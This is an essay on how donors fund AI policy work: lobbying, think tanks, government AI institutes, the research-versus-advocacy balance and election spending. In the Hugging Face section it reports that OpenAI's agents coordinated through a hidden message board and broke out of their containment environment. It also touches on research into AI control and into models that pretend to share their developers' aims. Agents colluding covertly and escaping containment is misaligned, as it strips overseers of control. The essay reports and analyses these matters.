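Contacts are worth money. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator generated about 24% less revenue after the senator left office. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so clients had presumably been paying that part of the fee for the connection. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that when politicians moved to committees with different subjects, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch subjects too.

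Those studies measure what clients pay for and what lobbyists work on, and clients may be wasting their money. A better test of whether experts can change policy comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran an experiment across 2,150 municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters, which is a large effect for one briefing. But reminder letters cost almost nothing, and they don't face the powerful opposition that a law delaying a company's next product does.

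For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal lobbying issues for four years. Policy did not change on roughly 60% of them. Where it did change, it usually changed substantially, and the side with more money did not reliably win. This suggests that small groups can win against rich opponents, but that funders can't count on a result from every grant.

The evidence on think tanks is weaker than any of this, because several groups can claim credit for the same law and nobody can test whether it would have passed without one of them.

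### What has to be built

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee in government costs about $350,000 a year in total. If we use that figure for technical staff and the $300,000 already assumed for other policy staff, a small new group might look like this. The times are rough guesses.

| What the group needs | People | Cost per year | Time before it is useful |
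|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff who understand current models | 4 | $1.4M | 6 to 12 months |
| People who have drafted legislation | 2 | $0.6M | 3 to 6 months |
| People whom members of both parties know | 4 | $1.2M | Months if they come from Congress, years if not |
| A record of accuracy | 1 | $0.3M | 3 to 5 years |
| An office in the capital and people to run it | 2 | $0.6M | A few months |
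| Total | 13 | $4.1M | |

Legislative drafting is the skill technical people are most likely to overlook. Congress has its own lawyers to write the final text, but somebody has to tell them which law to amend, which agency should be in charge and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. These choices also affect which committee gets the bill. When Wiblin worried that a big public programme for AI safety might pay for capabilities research, Klein replied that Congress deals with this all the time by writing the purpose of the money into the appropriation, and somebody has to suggest that wording too.

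Contacts in both parties protect a group's access to lawmakers when power changes hands. A group with contacts in only one party can lose most of that access in a single election, and the lobbying study shows how quickly a connection to a senator loses its value. Hiring former congressional staff is the fastest way to get these contacts, but after a few years those hires will know fewer of the staff in office.

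A record of accuracy takes the longest to build because other people have to see the group be right, preferably about something it had a reason to exaggerate. The one employee in the table checks claims before publication and corrects any errors found afterwards. One badly wrong forecast could undo several years of this person's work, particularly if the group warns about extinction.

At $4.1 million a year, such a group would take about 5% of the estimated policy giving in 2025. Donors could afford ten of them, but ten groups would need 40 people with good contacts in Congress, all calling the same few offices. The second or third group might add different expertise or know different members, but the tenth would mostly add calls that go unanswered.

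### Four groups outside government

The cryptocurrency group that Klein remembered is Coin Center, which Jerry Brito helped to found in 2014. Klein was probably thinking of the fight in August 2021, when a trillion-dollar Senate infrastructure bill required cryptocurrency "brokers" to report their customers' trades to the tax authorities. The bill defined brokers so broadly that it seemed to include people who only wrote software or ran the network. Coin Center had only about a dozen people, but after seven years of getting to know congressional staff it had become important to the bill, and senators from both parties agreed on narrower wording. One senator then blocked the change for reasons unrelated to cryptocurrency, and the bill became law with the original definition. The Treasury later said that it did not mean to treat people who only ran the network as brokers, so the work was not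 entirely wasted.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities is older and bigger. Robert Greenstein, who had run federal food programmes under President Carter, founded it in 1981 and led it for nearly 40 years. It quickly produces reliable estimates of how a budget proposal would affect poor households, which is what a staffer with a hearing the next morning needs. If Klein is right that it has fewer than 200 staff, it would cost less than $60 million a year at $300,000 per employee. He credits it with an "incredible" amount of good for the social safety net. That is one journalist's judgement, but a forty-year record is easier to judge than one famous week. The centre is well to the left of most Republicans, so a group can evidently achieve a lot with most of its allies in one party, if it can wait for that party to win.

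Open Philanthropy's funding gave CSET a faster start. The founding grant in 2019 was $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, enough for about 37 people at $300,000 each. Officials already knew the founding director, Jason Matheny, because he had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Schumer gave his speech at CSIS, not CSET, so it isn't evidence that the grant paid off.

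The careers of CSET's staff are better evidence. Matheny joined the White House in 2021, as did Saif Khan, who had studied the AI chip supply chain at CSET and went to the National Security Council. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Designing those restrictions well required understanding the supply chain. The administration might have imposed them without CSET, because both parties supported rivalry with China. But within four years of opening, CSET had the research and the right people, and people concerned about AI risk had funded both.

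ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), tries to inform every lawmaker instead of finding the seven who matter. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, its staff brief members of the UK Parliament one at a time about extinction risk, then ask them to publicly support binding regulation.

According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. That is about four lawmakers a week if the briefings began in December 2024, where the report's coverage starts. More than 110 UK lawmakers have joined its coalition. In the report, ControlAI also claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

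These are impressive numbers for a little over a year's work, but they come from the group itself and measure activity more than change. A backbencher risks very little by signing a statement, and some of the signatories may already have been worried. If Klein is right about the seven, 279 briefings could still miss most of them. But nobody can be sure in advance who the seven will be. A backbencher who sat through a briefing in 2025 may be a minister when the window opens, so briefing widely is partly insurance. This doesn't settle whether donors should prefer this sort of campaigning to research like CSET's.

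### Lending experts to lawmakers

A fellowship avoids the problem of contacts by placing an expert in a lawmaker's office. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, started TechCongress in 2015 to place engineers and scientists with members and committees of Congress for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, does the same for experts in AI and biosecurity, and also places them in federal agencies and think tanks.

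Fellowships do well on replaceability because a congressional office that gets a computer scientist for free probably would not have hired one otherwise. Some fellows stay in government and become someone colleagues consult. If each fellow costs $150,000 a year, including recruitment and training, the $4.1 million for a 13-person group would pay for 27 fellows.

However, a fellow works for a member of Congress, who may want help with broadband rather than AI. A donor can choose which fellowships to fund but can't legitimately tell the fellows what to advise, and critics have asked whether the funders' views influence that advice anyway. Most fellows are also early in their careers. Twenty-seven of them scattered across Congress could explain a proposal very well, but someone outside would still have to write it.

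### Expertise inside government

Klein also wanted governments to have their own experts, and imagined a place with "300 excellent AI experts" and high pay. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, 300 people would cost $105 million a year. Britain, unlike the United States, has built something on roughly that scale.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023. It tests leading models before their release and briefs officials on what it finds. *Director*, a job advertisement for the head of AISI, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. Mint's *AI oversight* gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. Most of AISI's salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (roughly $85,000 to $190,000), plus a generous pension.

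The American equivalent started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. That would pay for 28 people at $350,000 each and leave almost nothing for computing power. IFP counts $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

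IFP estimates that $26 million a year would buy a centre that could run basic tests of new models, and $84 million one that could do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. In the larger version, $52 million goes to four kinds of work:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6M |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7M |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2M |
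| Bringing leading AI researchers into government | $3.5M |

The rest pays for managers, support staff, outside contracts, computing power and other overheads. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. To match Britain as a share of total government spending, the United States would have to spend $850 million.

Besides its funding problems, the centre is likely to struggle to recruit. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would need more. Base salaries for research jobs at frontier companies start well above that, not counting shares. Few people are likely to take such a pay cut to join an employer whose name, director and purpose may change within two years.

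The centre's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since.

The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI models. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd called for publication to resume, according to his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.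 ABC News quotes critics who fear that the move will lead officials to soften or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes, while others hope that it will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but a technical body can't build a record of accuracy with anyone outside the White House if it can't publish.

The centre has these problems despite having support in Washington. In January, FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, had told Congress the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) contains a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

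In June, a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A basis in law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre, but Congress could still stop funding it. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff and a budget of around $22 million a year, until a new majority ended its funding in 1995.

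In Britain, the prime minister now acts on AISI's advice directly. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI had written to him about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI thought AI might become too capable for people to control, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this. Telling the prime minister about that uncertainty is a good way to keep his trust if the danger turns out to be smaller than AISI feared.

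Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will also publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss. These are promises, and the statement contains no British law on frontier AI. Two days earlier, Burnham had telephoned Amodei and Hassabis, much as Biden consulted Altman and Hassabis in 2023. Unlike Biden, Burnham had more than a hundred technical people of his own who could check what the executives told him.

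### The Hugging Face breach as a test

American policymakers had a warning in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at cyberattacks. IFP says the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and that weeks later the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's model.

The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a hidden message board and broken out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. The breakout needed a quick, independent investigation, and OpenAI called in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The government's own testing centre lost its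 director the same month.

Three people working for six days, at $350,000 each for a 250-day working year, cost about $25,000, not counting the time to write it up. But OpenAI could call on Redwood only because Redwood already existed and had staff who understood how an AI agent might evade its controls. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November for research on AI control and on models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Klein had made the same argument about public institutions in 2023. He said that even if their original purpose isn't quite the one you want, you have somewhere to start when they need to refocus.

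Coefficient counts that grant as technical safety, as almost any reasonable classification would. But in July the grant paid for work that a policy institution might have done, so part of the apparent neglect of policy, though only part, comes from how grants are labeled. Greenblatt and his colleagues could explain what the agents did, but turning their findings into rules still requires the people who draft laws and know committee staff.

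The investigators also had no power to compel OpenAI to cooperate. OpenAI chose them and let them in. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing the airline's invitation, and it can demand records that the airline would rather withhold. Donations cannot give METR or Redwood that authority.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the arrangement as a stopgap. According to TNW, he thinks philanthropy can move faster than government and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says the American and British institutes have struggled to keep their staff. The speed argument is convincing for July, but it gets weaker with every month in which the government could have hired investigators and did not.

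Britain responded to the summer's incidents with more funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, nearly twice its existing annual budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that £40 million will go to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The American centre's budget was still $10 million a year in November.

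In Kingdon's terms, both countries had the same problem, and both had proposals ready, including Obernolte's bill. But their politics differed, since Trump had rejected new guardrails on AI while Burnham was looking for some. More money for American policy groups could not have changed Trump's mind by October, but it could pay for people to keep the proposals up to date and get to know the new members of Congress who arrive in January.

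## Dividing policy money between research and advocacy

People who agree that AI policy needs more money disagree about how to divide it between research and advocacy. Policy research includes keeping a proposal up to date, and advocacy starts with getting to know new members of Congress.

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, published a count. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks the field should have more advocates than researchers.

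### What the count includes

Green-Lowe looked through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mostly by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" counted as an advocate. He sorted managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, people who train or recruit others, and anyone who wants to leave decisions about AI entirely to companies.

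He shares his list only on request, because some of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but his figures show how much some of his choices affect the ratio. He left out CAIP's ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers raises it to 4.0. Adding 64 researchers at three British organisations, whose work American officials could also use, raises it to 4.8.

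Counting people by job title is a bigger problem, because many think-tank fellows also brief congressional staff. Green-Lowe calculates that if every researcher spends 10% of their time on advocacy and is half as good at it as a professional, the country has the equivalent of about 2.8 researchers per advocate. If they spend 25% of their time on advocacy and are as good at it as professionals, it has the equivalent of 152 researchers and 106 advocates, or about 1.4 researchers per advocate. Nobody has surveyed how these researchers spend their time.

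### When a field has too many researchers

Green-Lowe argues that policy research reduces risk mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does little good when there are fewer than 60 advocates. He compares policy work to building houses, where a surveyor who lays out the plots well is very useful to a crew of a thousand, but both members of a crew of two should probably be building.

In a simple model, influence equals the number of advocates multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the advocates then doubles influence, while doubling the researchers raises it by 41%. Green-Lowe's 258 people would have the most influence in this model if 172 were advocates and 86 were researchers, twice as much as they have now.

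However, in the model, the hundredth advocate adds as much as the first. Klein's claim that about seven people end up mattering on any issue suggests otherwise. If doubling the number of advocates raised influence by only 10%, the present split would be about right. If influence is *A*^*a* × *R*^*b*, where *A* is the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is *b*/*a*. The present ratio is therefore right only if returns to advocacy diminish much faster than returns to research.

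Advocacy groups may compete for time in Congress, where CAIP's staff estimated that a typical aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Some funders worry that a weak group uses up time that a better one could have had. There seems to be more room for advocacy outside Congress. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, recalls senior people telling him that an institution was already covered, when one person had given one talk there in 2023. ControlAI had a similar experience in Britain, where people advised it to talk to lawmakers about current issues instead of extinction. But Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that it won its supporters in Parliament by warning about extinction.

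Money for advocacy could also fail to help if there are too few advocates to hire. More than ten programmes train people for AI safety research, and as of 2025 none trained them specifically for advocacy. But in 2026 a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts said he had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the past year. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that in Britain, at least, funding for posts was scarcer than people to fill them.

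### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP wanted Congress to license the most powerful AI systems, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted more modest bills on cybersecurity and whistleblowers. In about two years, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers.

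At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for a policy employee, ten people would have cost $6 million over two years, or about $15,000 a meeting. This estimate is probably too high, since CAIP was a small nonprofit and may not have had ten staff throughout. The effect of the meetings is also unclear, and a former employee who wrote about the closure said nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

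CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it, but most other big funders had not. The same former employee blamed funders for setting the bar for advocacy too high, but also faulted the group for hiring too quickly, lacking technical expertise, and losing two founding members early after disagreements about direction. The closure is weak evidence of a bias against advocacy, because a funder could reasonably have rejected a research group with the same problems.

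The group closed after two years, which is usually too little time to build a record of accuracy. The attack on Hugging Face, when the group's contacts would have been most useful, came about a year later.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie makes a broader case than Green-Lowe. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of work, and warns readers to discount his argument for that reason. He thinks researchers have already identified many useful measures that governments and companies aren't using. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could check whether an order would help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Trump's AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but the United States still doesn't require it.

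Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who now thinks that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger of misaligned AI. Shlegeris has become more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or desire to carry out. If he is right, a law requiring those measures would be much more valuable than an idea for another one.

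By Segerie's count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it, and the number has been doubling roughly every five and a half months. He thinks only about three members would push for safety even if it hurt them politically. He would like at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three.

His most striking figures come from Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, who tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% if the world carries on much as now, but 7% under a strong international agreement that slows AI down. Greenblatt later raised the lower figure to 19%. Such an agreement would be very valuable under either estimate, but the estimates don't cover how much one more advocate would raise the chance of getting it. Raising that chance from 2% to 2.1% would be worth far less than raising it from 2% to 10%.

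Awareness of the broader problem of losing control of AI is low, but Segerie's word search makes it look much lower than it is. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "takeover" in one and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader then had an AI model go through all of them and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie checked a group of the most relevant submissions and replied that only about nine described the danger as extinction or people permanently losing power.

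He is more convincing about what happens after a warning. He concedes that Mythos, the Anthropic model released in spring 2026, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil society groups combined. But when he met ministers' advisers afterwards, most of them considered only cyberattacks, and some asked whether Anthropic was exaggerating to sell its product. They needed to hear that the trend was real from someone who had no product to sell.

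Segerie cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations had only a small effect on attitudes, about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from different people, and that funders should stop treating overlap between groups as waste. A sceptical funder might instead conclude that meetings are an expensive way to change minds. Repetition probably matters in politics, but it also makes each policymaker more expensive to persuade.

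### Why funders are more careful with advocacy

A failed research project usually wastes only some money and a researcher's time, but a failed advocacy campaign can leave the cause worse off than before. If one party comes to see AI safety as the other party's issue, its members may vote against measures they would once have supported. The Senate vote on state AI laws in 2025, discussed below, shows that the issue still had support in both parties, so Segerie is too quick to dismiss this worry on the grounds that AI policy is already partisan.

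A successful campaign can also do harm if it wins the wrong law. Congress seldom repeals a law completely, so a bad rule may last for decades. Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, thinks that early action would lock in a poor approach and that the federal government is too incompetent to be trusted with more. Segerie replies that they disagree mainly about the size of the danger, and that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, waiting is much worse than passing a clumsy law. This reply holds only if the law would reduce that chance. Advocates can limit the harm from a mistake by asking for laws that expire unless Congress renews them.

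Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a different worry. He thinks alarming people without giving them anything useful to do can lead them to join the race to build AI. OpenAI's founding is an example. Segerie accepts part of this but says advocates now have plenty of specific requests to make.

Advocates can also damage experts' credibility. CeSIA gets invited to technical meetings partly because it looks like a serious research organisation, and Segerie admits that international institutions limit how far pure advocacy groups can go. He thinks different groups should play different roles. That seems right, so a funder shouldn't turn every research group into a campaign group, even if advocacy is short of money.

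These are good reasons to examine the leaders of an advocacy group more closely than a researcher, but they don't justify refusing to fund advocacy at all. Lawmakers will write rules for AI whether or not donors fund advocacy, and companies with a stake in those rules are already talking to lawmakers.

### Tax law and the cost of a gift

Tax law also pushes large funders towards 501(c)(3) charities. The IRS penalises a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying, and a foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) has to monitor how the group spends the money. Most donor-advised funds, which let people take a deduction now and choose charities later, don't give to 501(c)(4)s. Coefficient Giving can support them, and in August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that works on both present harms and catastrophic risks. It has publicly reported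 few other grants to 501(c)(4)s. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, leaves 501(c)(4)s out of its AI recommendations.

The law explains only part of this. Talking to lawmakers about a danger in general, without asking them to support or oppose a bill, usually doesn't count towards a charity's lobbying limit. Under the optional test described earlier, ten charities that each spent $5 million a year could together spend $4 million on lobbying. Some funders are also wary of publicly opposing particular companies or politicians. And grantmakers tend to have research backgrounds, so they can assess a paper more easily than a private conversation with a Senate aide.

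The former CAIP employee guessed that direct advocacy gets about 2.5% of AI safety funding, and was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. At 2.5%, advocacy would have received $14 million of the $566 million that the main funders gave in 2025, or 17% of the estimated $85 million for policy. By Green-Lowe's count, advocates are 22% of the American policy workforce. Both estimates of advocacy's share of AI policy resources are shaky, but both are around a fifth.

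Individual donors face fewer obstacles. For example, a donor with an income of $5 million might plan to give $1 million in cash to a charity. Since the start of 2026, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 tax-and-spending law, has barred donors from deducting the first 0.5% of income they give. She can't deduct the first $25,000, which leaves $975,000. Her top tax rate is 37%, but the law caps the deduction's value at 35 cents per dollar, so she saves $341,250 in federal tax and the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) without a deduction.

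The 501(c)(4) gets about a third less money, so it has to do 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Under the old rules, the charitable gift would have cost her $630,000, and the 501(c)(4) would have needed to do 1.59 times as much good per dollar. The calculation assumes she makes no other charitable gifts that year. If she had already given $25,000 elsewhere, she could deduct the whole $1 million, and the gift would cost her $650,000. A state tax deduction would lower that cost further, and shares that have gone up in value need a separate calculation.

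The tax advantage disappears for some smaller donors. An engineer with an income of $3 million gets no deduction on the first $15,000 she gives each year. If she gives only that much, the gift costs her the same whether it goes to a think tank or a lobbying group.

### How much each side spends on lobbying

In 2026 an appeal to donors claimed that the AI industry had spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000. The two figures imply a ratio of more than 300 to 1, but both need correcting.

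The figure for industry seems to rest on Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), which found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, the year's total would be about $123 million. But the analysis overstates AI lobbying by counting everything a client paid under any filing that mentions AI, robotics or even smart glasses, including fees for lobbying on unrelated subjects. It also leaves out in-house lobbyists, which understates the total.

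The $92 million also includes money from outside the industry. One of the firms Bloomberg Government names represents the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. The total probably includes fees from ARI too, because ARI hires outside firms to lobby on AI.

The claimed maximum of $310,000 is too low if Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts as a safety group. ARI reported $230,000 of lobbying expenses for July to September 2024 alone (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Legis1, a political data company, puts ARI's total from April 2024 to early 2026 at $2.81 million. That total may count $980,000 twice, because lobbying groups have to include outside firms' fees in their own expenses and the firms report the same fees as income. Without the double counting, the total would be $1.83 million. ARI therefore spent between $0.9 million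 and $1.6 million a year, about three to five times the claimed maximum.

| Who spent it | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of outside lobbying firms | $92M | January to September 2025, filings that mention AI or related terms |
| Microsoft | $10.1M | 2025, all subjects |
| Anthropic | $1.97M | April to June 2026, all subjects |
| OpenAI | $1.2M | April to June 2026, all subjects |
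| ARI | $1.83M to $2.81M | About two years from April 2024 |
| Encode | $90,000 | Three federal filings |

The Microsoft figure comes from Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republishes research by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The two AI companies' figures are in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The figure for Encode, a youth-founded advocacy group, comes from Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*.

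OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in three months, about 8 to 14 times ARI's quarterly average. This is a fairer comparison than 300 to 1, though the companies and safety groups aren't clearly on opposite sides. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and many safety groups want stricter rules on all three.

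Companies also have far more people lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists, although most also worked on other issues. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91, more than all the full-time advocates in Green-Lowe's count. The 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists are all companies or business groups.

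Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Safety advocates have had more money to spend since 2025. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), says it has raised $80 million, and $20 million of that came from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Much of the group's work concerns elections, which federal lobbying disclosures don't cover. The disclosures also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where safety groups have had more success than in Congress.

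### What advocates have won

The first big test was California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with support from Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, have outside auditors check their compliance, and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California.

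Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after the legislature had passed it, objecting that it covered models based on their cost rather than their use. But he then asked a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier AI, and their June 2025 report supplied much of the content of a new bill from Wiener, SB 53. Newsom would have had little reason to commission that research without the advocacy for SB 1047.

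Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Its official sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which works mainly on state laws. Anthropic's endorsement made it harder for other companies to call the rules unworkable. The leading companies already published similar frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mainly made it harder for them to stop.

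None of this would have mattered much if Congress had stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on such enforcement, in the tax-and-spending bill that also changed the rules on charitable deductions. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Legis1 lists the bill among those ARI lobbied on, and other safety groups campaigned against the ban.

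AI safety groups were a small part of the side that defeated the ban. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected to it, as did child safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year compromise, then dropped it hours before the vote. After that the ban was clearly going to fail, and senators had little reason to be seen supporting it. The fight had therefore been less one-sided than the 99 votes suggest.

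Their contribution could have been good value anyway. If ARI spent $400,000 on the fight and raised the chance of defeating the ban by one percentage point, then going from certain defeat to certain victory would cost $40 million at the same rate, slightly more than Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research. If ARI raised the chance by five points, the equivalent cost would be $8 million. Nobody knows how much ARI changed the odds, and the effect could be close to zero. The victory also needs defending, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

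New York's RAISE Act is closer to a win for advocates alone, though a partial one. The Secure AI Project worked closely with its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether it makes companies more careful. It is also too early to tell what advocates contributed to Illinois's SB 315 of 2026.

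Public opinion probably made all these laws easier to pass. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Bloomberg Government, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that polls favour the safety side even though the industry has more money. Public opinion helps explain why senators didn't want to defend a ban on state laws. It explains much less about what SB 53 or the RAISE Act contains, because few voters have a view on how quickly a company should report an incident to the state. A small group with someone who can draft legislation is most likely to have made the difference on details like these.

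## AI company money in elections and policy groups

Alex Bores, one of the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund a network that advertised against Bores, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave $1 million to the network that advertised for him.

People who work at or invest in AI companies sometimes justify it by saying they will get rich and can then spend the money on making AI safe. The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which a lot of AI money was spent on politics, so they are a good test of how building first and paying for policy later works in practice.

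### The two networks and their results

Leading the Future organised first. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, launched it alongside Brockman and others in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The group wants a single, light set of federal rules to override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Networks* says the group copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with one arm for each party. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might not have existed if Anthropic hadn't been promoting state AI laws.

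Public First formed in response and has a similar structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and the third, also called Public First, works with both parties.

NDTV Profit reported the results for both networks in the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

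| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63M | At least $54M |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

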